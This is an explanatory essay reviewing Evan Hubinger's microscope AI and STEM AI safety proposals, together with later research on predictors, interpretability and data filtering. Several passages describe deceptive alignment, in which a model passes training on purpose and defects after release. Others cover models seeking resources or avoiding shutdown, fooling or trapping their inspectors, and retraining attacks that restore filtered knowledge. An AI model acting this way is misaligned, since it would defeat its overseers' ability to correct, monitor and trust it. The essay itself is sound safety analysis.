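# Microscope AI and STEM AI: Evan Hubinger's two proposals for safety through restriction

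## What are microscope AI and STEM AI, and how did Hubinger judge them?

Microscope AI and STEM AI are two proposals for making advanced artificial intelligence safe by restricting it. Under microscope AI, developers train a model to predict data, and it never takes actions. People examine its internals to find out what it has learned about the data, then use that knowledge in their own decisions. Under STEM AI, the model solves problems for people, but developers train it only on science, engineering and mathematics and check that it isn't modeling anything else. A model that has never learned about people should be much worse at tricking them.

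Both descriptions come from Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Hubinger was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In May 2020 he posted the overview on the AI Alignment Forum, a site where safety researchers publish their work, and that December he put a paper version on the arXiv preprint server. The overview covers only plans for building advanced AI with machine learning as it then existed. Hubinger left out plans to find a different kind of AI, to gain a decisive lead with some other technology, or to get the world to agree not to build advanced AI.

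Hubinger also cautioned that the eleven proposals are his own versions, chosen for analysis, and that their inventors might not endorse them. Microscope AI, for example, was the idea of Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, so a flaw in Hubinger's version may not be a flaw in Olah's.

### How a trained model can go wrong

Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it scores better on the training examples. After training, they know that the model scored well on those examples, but not what, if anything, it is trying to do. Hubinger used a maze to explain the danger in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*.

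Suppose the training mazes are small and a green arrow marks the end of each. A model could do well with a bundle of rules of thumb about when to turn left and right. It could also do well by looking at the whole maze, searching through the possible paths and taking the best one. A model of this searching kind is a mesa-optimizer: a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. ("Mesa" is the opposite of "meta". Gradient descent is an optimizer too, and the model sits one level below it.)

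In training, the arrow is always at the end of the maze, so gradient descent cannot distinguish a model that seeks the end from one that seeks arrows. In larger mazes with the arrow somewhere else, the arrow-seeker will navigate expertly to the wrong spot. Hubinger finds this more worrying than a model that gets lost, because the arrow-seeker is still using its skill, but in pursuit of the wrong goal.

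Hubinger most fears deceptive alignment, in which a model with other goals behaves well in training so that training won't change them. Suppose a model trained to reach the end of mazes instead cares about reaching arrows, in all future mazes as well as the current one, and has worked out that gradient descent will change this goal if it goes for arrows now. Its best plan is to go to the end of every training maze and switch to arrows after release. Extra test mazes won't expose it, because it will pass them on purpose. It doesn't need to be sure when training is over, because it can gamble by going for the arrow some fraction of the time.

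That sounds contrived, and Hubinger granted in the Future of Life Institute interview that disbelief is a reasonable first reaction. He answered with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, a colleague at MIRI, in which God wants people who live by the Bible. Jesus does so because he shares God's aims, Martin Luther because he wants to work out what the Bible requires and do it, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to go to heaven. Being like Jesus or Luther each takes one particular set of aims, but a person with almost any aim would act like Pascal if he believed in heaven and hell. Similarly, almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to behave as its trainers want during training.

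Counts of possible models are weak evidence on their own, because gradient descent does not pick models at random. Hubinger therefore added an argument about simplicity. Gradient descent can make a goal-seeking model deceptive just by giving it a longer time horizon and making it think a bit more about being in training, whereas giving it exactly the right goal takes careful tuning. He called all of this speculation but thought deception might be the default outcome of many training procedures.

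One possible safeguard is myopia, which means choosing an output by a fixed standard and not by its later consequences. For example, a model might answer a person's questions and also have to predict what that person will say. If it isn't myopic, it might give simpler, less useful answers because a person who relies on them is easier to predict, whereas a myopic model would give whatever answer best fits its standard. A model that ignores later consequences has no reason to wait for a better opportunity to act, so a developer who could verify myopia would rule out deception without having to detect it. Hubinger hoped that myopia would be easier to check for than deception. When a forum reader asked whether an algorithm could check for it, he replied that nobody really knew yet.

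Any such check needs transparency tools (also called interpretability tools), which are methods for reading what a neural network represents and computes. For instance, Olah's team at OpenAI had found that an image model recognized cars by combining wheel and window detectors and looking for windows on top of wheels. Both microscope AI and STEM AI depend on much better tools of this kind than existed in 2020. Hubinger doubted that a tool would stay reliable against a model that was actively trying to fool it, so he preferred checks that keep deception from arising during training to checks that look for it afterwards.

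### The four tests

Hubinger puts every proposal through the same four tests, two for safety and two for usefulness.

Outer alignment is the question of whether a model that did best on the training objective would be one we want. The standard example of failure is an AI that is told to maximize paperclips and does so, ruining everything else. Inner alignment is the question of whether training produces a model that pursues the training objective. The arrow-seeker fails at inner alignment, although its training objective, reaching the end of the maze, was fine.

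Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

Half the tests in Hubinger's safety review concern usefulness, because otherwise "do nothing" would win. A team that builds nothing has no chance of causing a catastrophe itself, but others will keep building, and the world will be in as much danger as before. He wants a proposal to lower overall existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final). It could do so by showing others how to build AI safely, by helping with alignment research, or by giving its owners a large enough lead to make later systems safe too. This requirement is especially hard for restricted systems to meet, because each further limit brings them closer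 to doing nothing.

Hubinger judges microscope AI and STEM AI fairly similarly on the four tests. He thinks both probably fail outer alignment in the limit of perfect training, hopes transparency tools would prevent that failure in practice, and considers performance competitiveness one of the biggest doubts about each.

### Are these the right tests?

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, welcomed the overview but had a doubt about the first test. In a comment on the forum version of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, he wrote that he did not usually think of outer alignment in terms of optimal behavior. The optimal behavior for a real objective in the real world can be strange in ways that may not matter. For arguably any loss function (the error score that training tries to reduce), the best possible policy is to hack the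 score so that it always reads zero, or even minus infinity. Hardly any objective would therefore pass the test if it were applied strictly.

Another reader of the forum post was confused by the same definition. Hubinger had listed the risk that a perfect predictor might be harmful as a failure of outer alignment. The reader suggested that if you want unbiased prediction and get a scheming optimizer, that is a failure of inner alignment. Hubinger replied that he judges outer alignment at the optimum. A perfect predictor would have to do something like ideal Bayesian reasoning over every program that could have produced its data. If that ideal is itself dangerous, the failure is one of outer alignment, because the developers got the model they trained for and it was harmful.

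The reply makes the definition consistent but doesn't address Shah's question of whether the optimum is worth asking about. Shah seems to be right about the two restricted systems. Hubinger counts outer alignment against both but doesn't rule either out, because the bad behavior may never occur in a model anyone actually trains. The safety case then depends almost entirely on inner alignment.

A different commenter doubted that competitiveness divides into two kinds, because more training keeps improving performance. If so, any handicap can be described equally well as more expensive training or as weaker results, and the only real quantity is how efficiently a method turns resources into performance. Hubinger presents the split as new, though Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had divided the idea into performance, cost and date two months earlier.

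Someone replied that most training setups eventually stop improving without better algorithms, as happened with the playing strength of DeepMind's game program AlphaZero. The objector accepted this for a single model but not for a family of models, since GPT-3 presumably cost more to train than GPT-2 and its better results partly depended on that extra spending. Another reply was that a team pays for training once but suffers from poor performance repeatedly. The person who had cited AlphaZero was not satisfied with this defense, arguing that training cost and performance would still be a single measure if enough training could always achieve any level of performance. They are separate measures because it usually can't.

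The split may or may not hold for ordinary systems, but it clearly holds for restricted ones, because the restriction itself limits what they can do. Microscope AI takes no actions, so no training budget will let it run a factory at machine speed.

### Restrictions on use, on knowledge and on the task

Shah's summary in the forum thread also shows how much these two proposals differ from the rest. Seven of the eleven proposals combine a recursive training method with a check for robustness. "Recursive" here means, roughly, that AI systems help people supervise the training of AI systems. In iterated amplification, for example, developers train a model to imitate a person who has help from earlier versions of the model, then repeat the process. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. The check may be inspection of the model with transparency tools, periodic oversight,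 or extra training that directly lowers the chance of catastrophe as an overseer assesses it.

Two more proposals pair such a check with a non-recursive method. One rewards agents for cooperating and following instructions in a shared environment. The other, narrow reward modeling, uses human feedback to learn what people want in a single domain and trains an agent to pursue it there.

Hubinger's other nine proposals all try to get a system to do what people want, and then check that it does. Microscope AI and STEM AI don't involve teaching a model what people want. Their safety is supposed to come from something the system lacks, and developers check that the restriction holds by searching a microscope model for signs of optimization and a STEM model for thoughts about anything outside its subjects. Narrow reward modeling is the most similar of the nine, since Hubinger would confine that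 agent to one domain, but within that domain it still acts on what it has learned about what people want.

Microscope AI restricts how a model is used, while STEM AI restricts what it learns. A microscope AI can be trained on any data, including data about human behavior, and may learn a great deal, but it never acts on what it has learned. A STEM AI can design a new molecule or machine for people to build, but it should have no understanding of people.

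Developers could also restrict the task, as in the strawberry problem, a test case from MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI must duplicate a strawberry at the cellular level without catastrophic side effects. Such a system may act in the world and know whatever the work requires, but it has a single job that ends. Neither of Hubinger's proposals limits the task this way. People could use microscope AI on any dataset and apply the results to any decision, and Hubinger imagines STEM AI working on everything from protein folding to nanotechnology. An argument that one small, finite job is safe would therefore not apply to either proposal.

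A reader of the forum post graded all eleven proposals by intuition on how much power to take over the world each would give and how much they would trust it in unfamiliar situations. Microscope AI got the lowest grade for power and the highest for trust. STEM AI got "low" for power and "medium" for trust. Narrow reward modeling also got "medium" for trust, but "high" for power.

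## Microscope AI: can people learn from a powerful model without letting it act?

Suppose researchers want to know what causes a disease, and they have the medical records of millions of patients. With microscope AI they would proceed in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the records, such as which patients will fall ill.
2. Use transparency tools to check that the model is only predicting and isn't performing any optimization, and halt if it is.
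3. Use the tools to find out what the model has learned about the disease.
4. Let people decide what to do with that knowledge.

A model that predicts the disease well has probably learned something about its causes, and the researchers want that knowledge more than the predictions.

Hubinger had described the idea in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which he wrote after long discussions with Olah. Olah contrasted microscope AI with Google Translate, which people use for its output. A microscope version would be an interface to all the knowledge of language that the network has absorbed. In a comment under the post, Olah credited Nick Cammarata with coining the term "microscope AI" and said the idea was deeply influenced by the thinking of Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, who had written about using AI to augment human intelligence.

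Olah complained that safety researchers seemed to have accepted that somebody has to build agents (systems that act in the world to achieve goals), although no law requires it. But he agreed that agents would probably outcompete microscopes, and he put most of his hopes in other uses of interpretability, such as auditing models before release.

### Might a perfect predictor be dangerous?

Hubinger thinks microscope AI probably fails outer alignment. He bases this on an argument by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, that the "universal prior" is malign.

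The universal prior assigns a weight to every possible program. A program of length L bits gets a weight of 2^(−L), so a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. A perfect predictor, which no real computer can implement, would discard the programs that got the past data wrong and take a weighted vote of the rest to predict what comes next.

But some short programs simulate universes, and some of those universes could contain intelligent life. Their inhabitants might work out that people elsewhere are making decisions with the universal prior, and that the program simulating their own universe contributes to its predictions. They could then output correct predictions to keep their program from being ruled out, and a false one when something important depended on it.

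Such a program would matter only if it had a lot of weight, which it might if it were shorter than the honest program. The honest program has to specify the laws of physics and where in the universe the data come from, such as one particular camera, and specifying that source could take many bits. The manipulators' program can leave the source out because the manipulators choose which data to imitate. If that makes it shorter, it dominates the combined prediction, and past predictions can't expose it because both programs have been right every time.

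Hubinger doesn't think this rules out the proposal. The argument relies on a limit that no computer can reach, and approximations that run in a feasible amount of time might be completely fine. He seems right about the literal version of the argument, since a neural network is too small to simulate a civilization.

A weaker version of this concern remains, because a model could be influenced by manipulators just by reasoning about them. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, call this anthropic capture. The model concludes that its data probably come from a simulation run by some future hostile AI, and predicts whatever that AI would show it next. Simulations are irrelevant if the model has learned to predict one specific physical source of data, but they are among the candidates if it considers any process that might be generating its data. The simulation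 hypothesis doesn't improve a model's score in training, so the model may never devote capacity to it, but a sufficiently general search for explanations would include it anyway. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that developers could be confident of avoiding anthropic capture without some form of transparency tools.

### Can a model predict without optimizing?

Most of Hubinger's proposals allow a mesa-optimizer as long as it has the right goal or is myopic, but microscope AI is supposed to contain none. If that worked, it would avoid deceptive alignment, since the model would have no goals to hide. Hubinger sees two obstacles. Developers would have to catch optimization before the model became good enough at it to deceive them, and there may be no sensible distinction between modeling and optimizing.

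A model trained to predict a chess champion's moves may have to learn to search for ways to achieve a goal. Suppose developers train a model on the games of world champions, then give it a new position and ask what a champion would play. The position isn't in the records, so the model can't look up the answer. If the champion would find a forced checkmate in five moves, the model has to find it too. The obvious way is to search through possible moves and replies, compare where they lead and choose the best move. Pattern recognition might be enough in many positions, but that becomes less plausible the more deeply the champion calculates.

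The same goes for any subject that involves people making choices. To predict what price a company will set, a model may have to calculate the most profitable price. Hubinger thinks a "pure" world model would have to refuse such questions, answer them without optimization, or have some other feature that makes them safe. A model that refused them would leave out much of what people want to know.

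By 2023 Hubinger had largely given up on the strict version. He and his colleagues concede that any competent predictor in practice has to choose which parts of the world to model in detail, and so will be a mesa-optimizer in some capacity. They still think it might be feasible to align such a predictor. But this is a serious problem for step 2 of the microscope procedure, because a check that halts training at any sign of optimization would reject every predictor worth studying. The tools would have to distinguish harmless optimization from harmful optimization, which is much harder.

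A commenter on the Olah post suggested a more promising criterion, arguing that the important safety feature of microscope AI is that the model doesn't consider the consequences of its own outputs. By that standard the chess model is harmless, however hard it searches, because it searches over moves on a board and not over ways to influence whoever reads its answer. An agent can't have this feature, since even a robot vacuum cleaner has to predict what its motors will do to the floor. A question-answering system might have it, and if it does, it can't plan to deceive anyone. Hubinger replied that this was exactly what he wanted from myopia.

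Developers need a predictor that ignores its own influence entirely, a property Hubinger and colleagues call consequence-blindness. Myopia may not quite provide it. They imagine a model that forecasts share prices for traders who act on its forecasts. Even if the model optimizes only the accuracy of this one prediction, it might do best to predict a crash, because the traders would then sell and cause one. Consequence-blindness is hard even to define, partly because a forecast can also affect the world through other AIs that try to guess what it will be.

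Microscope AI is less exposed to this problem than a forecasting service because nobody has to act on the model's predictions, though people do act on what they find inside it. The same commenter half-jokingly suggested training the model under encryption in an underground bunker, then cutting the power before digging it up to look inside. Even that might not be enough, because an ambitious misaligned system could have left traps on its hard drive for the people who inspect it.

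### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

On training competitiveness, Hubinger was confident that developers could train powerful predictors at a competitive cost, as GPT-2 had already shown. He didn't know how expensive it would be to extract what those models had learned.

Olah was unusually optimistic about extracting knowledge from models. He thought that with enough work, people could translate a neural network into code they can understand, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. He also guessed that the concepts inside models would get clearer as models approached human ability, then increasingly alien beyond it. That would make microscope AI harder to use when it is most valuable, which is when the model knows things that people don't.

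The closest thing to a test of microscope AI comes from research on AlphaZero, which learned superhuman chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that its network contains many human chess concepts, although it never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues then looked for concepts that humans don't have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best grandmasters.

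They defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, represented by a vector v. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it searches through possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the line it preferred with lines it rejected. If z⁺ is the network's activity at some point along the preferred line and z⁻ the activity at the same point along a rejected one, they looked for the simplest v for which v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step. Such a v stands for something that AlphaZero's chosen plan has more of. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.)

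This produced many vectors, most of them useless. To filter them, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version on positions involving a given concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because the vectors could be reconstructed about as well from human games as from AlphaZero's, which suggested that the concepts weren't new.

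Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

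In one puzzle the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square, e3. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop from g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and only then retreats to e3. This takes an extra move, but the pawn push weakens Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn push, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

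This is decent evidence that people can learn something from a superhuman model's internals, but the sample is tiny. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the later puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's play in random positions would have helped settle this. The researchers ran that comparison only with the weaker versions of AlphaZero, which learned much faster from the selected positions than from random ones.

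The study also differs from microscope AI in two ways that matter for safety. First, AlphaZero was trained to win and searches explicitly, so it would fail step 2 immediately. Second, the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's recommended moves rather than from concepts read out of the network. The researchers used the network's internals only to select the puzzles, and nobody could say exactly what the puzzles for a given concept had in common. That's fine in chess, because AlphaZero isn't trying to manipulate anyone and play soon exposes a bad move. But learning from the recommendations of a model of politics or medicine would bring back the risk that microscope AI was meant to remove.

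*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to Olah's guess about alien concepts. In a different chess model, which plays at grandmaster level, the early layers represent human ideas such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy falls to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which account for the model's better play.

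Interpretability is therefore a long way from what the proposal needs. Schut and colleagues could find some useful concepts without finding them all, and their method misses any concept that the network doesn't represent as a simple direction. That is enough for discovery, where one new idea is a success, but not for the safety check, which has to establish that something dangerous is absent from the whole network.

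### Predictors that answer questions

Two later designs also use a predictor with no goals of its own, but they let it answer questions, so people don't have to extract everything from its internals.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* treats a language model as a predictor of what text would appear in the world, given some other text. To get useful work from it, you describe a situation in which somebody has done that work, and the model predicts the result. For instance, you might give it the title page of an excellent research paper and have it predict the rest.

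The main danger is that the model may predict the wrong author. An exceptionally strong chess game was almost certainly played by humans in 1990 and by machines in 2022. Similarly, if you ask for a complete solution to AI alignment, the model may predict that the most likely author is a hostile superintelligence trying to manipulate the reader, and imitate it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore propose describing to the model situations in which humans do the work and no powerful AI exists. This limits the method to roughly what a group of very capable people could achieve in perfect conditions over, say, five years. They accept that the method won't work for arbitrarily capable models, but hope it will work for long enough to help align the next models.

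*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious plan called "Scientist AI". It would combine a model that generates theories to explain data with another that uses those theories to answer questions, with explicit probabilities. People could use it for research, including research on how to build smarter AI safely. They could also use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

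*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gave the plan a formal safety argument. It proposes processing the training data so that most sources become records of who said what. A politician's claim that a policy works is then evidence about the politician as well as the policy, and the model has to explain the claim rather than simply learn to repeat it. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world, which is a version of the safety feature the commenter on the Olah post had in mind.

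The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a catastrophe despite the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few possible predictors do this, and that training does not directly select for them.

The result depends heavily on those assumptions, and the paper specifies what the data processing must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. The result also doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes. But it addresses a weakness of microscope AI, because the case for safety no longer requires someone to inspect an entire network and find no optimization.

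### Can microscope AI compete with agents?

Hubinger doubts that microscope AI would be performance competitive in jobs that need machine speed or fine motor control. It is also no help with large numbers of small decisions, where paying a person to make each one would cost too much.

Hubinger thought microscope AI might do well where a few important decisions matter most, as in running a company or doing AI research. Keeping a human in the loop is a relatively small burden there, and customers or business partners might even prefer to deal with a person. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he added that people could use a microscope to learn how AI systems and their training work, then use that knowledge to build a safer second system. This would help meet his requirement that a proposal reduce the overall danger.

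Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on general-purpose agents. Those companies now sell their best models as agents and use them in their own work, including AI research, one of the niches in which Hubinger gave microscope AI a good chance. An agent can suggest an experiment, write the code, run it and try again before a microscope team has worked out what its model knows. Even a customer who only wants knowledge will usually find it easier to ask a model a question than to study its internals.

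As Olah expected, microscope AI looks uncompetitive as a replacement for agents. He thought it could still work if the leading AI coalition had very good interpretability tools and a large lead, because the coalition might then stick with microscopes long enough to learn how to align agents. Without such a lead, developers have little reason to give up agents, since they can learn from a model by inspecting it and also deploy it. Deploying it would lose the safety benefit, which depended on never letting the model act.

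## STEM AI: is a model that knows only science and mathematics safer?

STEM AI restricts the model less than microscope AI does. The model produces answers to problems, so people can use its knowledge without first extracting it from the network. Developers train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, which Hubinger calls its sandbox, and use transparency tools to check that it isn't modeling anything outside that sandbox.

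A chemist could ask such a model for a catalyst, and a mathematician could ask it for a proof, but nobody could use it to write a speech or negotiate a contract.

### Why avoid modeling people?

Ramana Kumar and MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant make the fullest case for the restriction in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They begin with a city that wants an AI system to design its mass transit. Engineers first test the system on fake cities, and its designs look reasonable and come with arguments and supporting figures. Kumar and Garrabrant then ask whether the city should build what the system proposes for the real one.

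Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the design more if the system that produced it had no model of people. The engineers can only check whether a design looks good to them. If the system knows what they approve of, it may tailor its designs to win their approval, which would make that approval weaker evidence that the designs are good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material.

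Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose half of all designs are good, and good designs look good 95% of the time. Bad designs look good 5% of the time if the system knows nothing about its judges, and 60% of the time if it has a model of them. If g is the share of designs that are good and f is the share of bad designs that look good, then

P(good, given that it looks good) = 0.95g / (0.95g + f(1 − g)).

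| System | Bad designs that look good | Chance a good-looking design is good, if half are good | Same chance, if one in ten is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model of the judges | 5% | 95% | 68% |
| Has a model of the judges | 60% | 61% | 15% |

The engineers are equally careful in both rows. The last column is more worrying, because good designs are likely to be rare on hard problems, which are the ones people most want help with.

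Leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely. If the engineers reject bad designs and keep debugging the system until a design passes, they are also selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker, since it acts only when people revise the system.

The example is awkward for STEM AI, because a transit system is for people, and it's hard to design one without knowing when they travel or how far they will walk to a station. Kumar and Garrabrant admit this, and add that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever made them. The audit argument also matters least where human models are easiest to avoid, as in formal mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid and doesn't merely look convincing.

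Their other arguments don't depend on audits, and one concerns ordinary bugs. Suppose a team means to build a system for a limited task but makes such serious mistakes that the system pursues some objective without limit. Kumar and Garrabrant would rather the objective were something like puzzle solving than something close to human preferences, where an error as small as a flipped sign could aim the system at what people least want. An unlimited puzzle solver could still do terrible damage, but it wouldn't be aiming at misery. They also argue that if a system accurately cares about human values, its enemies can threaten the things it cares about.

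Hubinger emphasizes the argument about manipulation. A system that tries to hide its activity or break out of a secure computer has to guess what its overseers will overlook, which is much easier with a good psychological model of them. Kumar and Garrabrant think a system that models people is similar in design to one that manipulates them, so a small mistake could turn one into the other.

They also worry that a system trained to predict people will develop agent-like parts, since people are agents, though they think the added risk is small. The same problem came up for microscope AI with the chess predictor. Finally, a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

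Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider any of this decisive. They advise developers to decide early whether a system will model people, because it should either do so very well or not at all.

### A sandboxed model can build one that isn't

Hubinger argues that STEM AI probably fails outer alignment because of convergent instrumental goals, rather than the malign universal prior. Such goals, like getting more resources or avoiding being switched off, help with almost any other goal. The best possible solver of science problems might try to get more computers and laboratories than people are willing to give it. Hubinger hopes that a model that never considers anything outside its sandbox would never come into this conflict.

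That hope has a gap for inner alignment, because a model that reasons only about its sandbox can still create another model that reasons about other things. For example, a hospital might ask a STEM AI for a better way to discover drugs. The STEM AI reasons about chemistry and learning algorithms, and writes a program that learns from whatever data it gets. The hospital runs the program on its records, including years of doctors' notes, and the program learns a lot about people. The transparency check on the STEM AI would have found nothing wrong. A second model could also arise inside the first, as part of how the first solves a problem.

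Every inner alignment scheme has to ensure that its guarantees also hold for any models the first model creates. Hubinger considers this problem particularly bad for STEM AI, which seems right because the guarantee covers only the subjects the model reasons about and doesn't extend to what it creates.

As a remedy, Hubinger suggests that developers could either try to prevent all mesa-optimization, as in microscope AI, or make sure that any mesa-optimization is fully myopic.

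The first looks as hopeless for STEM AI as it did for microscope AI, because proving a theorem or designing a molecule usually means searching many possibilities for one that meets a goal.

Myopia is more promising. A myopic theorem prover would optimize only for whether its output is a valid proof, so planting a successor that pursues some later aim would not serve its objective. It might still build a second model to help find the proof, and that model might not be myopic, so the myopia condition has to cover every optimizer that arises.

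Hubinger suggests that either condition would be easier to enforce without human modeling, because a model that represents agents may be more likely to become an agent itself. If Kumar and Garrabrant are right that this effect is small, avoiding human modeling won't help much.

### Does useful science require a human perspective?

Hubinger left training competitiveness open in 2020. He pointed to progress in theorem proving and protein folding, but didn't know whether hard science would be easier or harder for machine learning than language or robotics. On performance competitiveness, he thought the restriction could massively limit what the system is good for. But cures for major diseases or advances in nanotechnology might be worth more than anything another kind of advanced AI could offer, and a developer who wanted AI for those benefits might be satisfied with STEM AI.

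A reader of the forum post doubted that such a system could exist, suspecting that useful and interesting science requires a human perspective. If so, a STEM AI would have to model people to be good at science.

AlphaFold is the best example of a specialized model that does important science without learning from books or web pages. DeepMind's system, which Jumper and colleagues described in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned from protein sequences and from structures that laboratories had already determined. Biologists had worked on the problem for about fifty years, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. People supplied the human perspective when they chose the problem and decided how to score the answers.

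AlphaFold solves one kind of problem, though, and a STEM AI is supposed to work across many fields. A system that broad would presumably have to learn from the scientific literature, which people wrote for other people. The reader's objection is therefore still serious for a general scientific AI, even though it fails for narrow systems.

The mathematical results of 2026 came largely from general models, which are trained on huge amounts of human writing and used for programming and conversation as well as mathematics. One of them, Anthropic's Fable, was used to find a counterexample that by July had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed, in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by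 brute force. Another general model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the benchmark FrontierMath in September, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* OpenAI's disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May is weaker evidence, because it came from an internal model that outsiders can't examine.

General models have become extremely good at mathematics, which should be STEM AI's best subject, while also doing everything else their customers pay for. This makes it harder for STEM AI to compete, because a company that trained only on STEM problems would have to match those models with less data and fewer products to sell.

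*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models, if trained for long enough, benefit even from text that developers usually consider poor. Its experiments were about the quality of data and not the subject, but they suggest that discarding most of the available text, as the developer of a STEM AI would, makes a model less capable.

The results don't show that a STEM AI is impossible. We can't infer from a general model's success at mathematics how much of the human text in its training data it needed. AlphaZero needed no human games because it could use the rules of chess to determine whether it had won, and a mathematical system can use a proof checker to determine whether its proofs are valid. Its training data wouldn't show which theorems people care about, but people could give it a list. Biology and engineering are harder because checking an answer often requires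 a slow and expensive experiment.

### Technology without alignment research

Hubinger's strategic objection to STEM AI is that it could make the world more dangerous even if it works and gives its owners new medicines and materials. Better technology makes other advanced AI easier to build, but STEM AI does nothing to make those later systems more likely to be aligned. He considers it the only one of his eleven proposals that can't be used for alignment research, because its safety depends on the model not thinking about people, which rules out thinking about how to align AI with them.

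This seems too strong. Some alignment research is mostly mathematics or engineering. Kumar and Garrabrant list several kinds that don't rely on human models, including containment, systems that people can safely interrupt, and measures of side effects. A STEM AI could help prove theorems about any of these.

A STEM AI that does AI research would learn about AI training and oversight. In Hubinger's account, a model must understand that training will change its goals before it can become deceptively aligned, and AI research would teach it this. A developer could therefore keep the model ignorant of people and still teach it most of what it needs to deceive them.

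As a partial remedy, Hubinger suggests having the STEM AI focus on technologies that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running it as software. Emulated researchers could presumably do the alignment work that the STEM AI can't. He finds it quite unclear whether this is possible or would help. The task is also an odd one for a model that is supposed to know nothing about people, since an emulation would itself be a very detailed model of a person.

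The owners might instead use their lead to invest heavily in aligning other systems. Hubinger thinks STEM AI could give them a decisive advantage for doing this. The plan would then depend on how they used that advantage. Kumar and Garrabrant have a similar worry, because they don't find it obvious how anyone would turn a solution to theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing into a better future.

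Someone could also misuse a STEM AI to kill people, for instance by having it design a pathogen, even if the model contained no information about people.

### Can developers keep knowledge out of a model?

STEM AI requires a model to become very capable in some subjects without learning another. To test whether this is possible, researchers have removed dangerous subjects from training data.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a trained classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the final stage. Filtering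 took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. When the models had to judge each answer separately, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

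The filtered models' ignorance was also fairly durable. It lasted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand.

That isn't much in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one run of this attack would cost about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the bigger obstacle, since the test's creators spent over $200,000 on their datasets and questions.

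A STEM AI's developers could keep the model private, which would reduce the risk of outsiders retraining it. They should worry more about what the model could learn from the text it reads while in use. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models used it well. A STEM AI that reads its users' messages or searches the web could pick up information about people in the same way, however carefully its training data was filtered.

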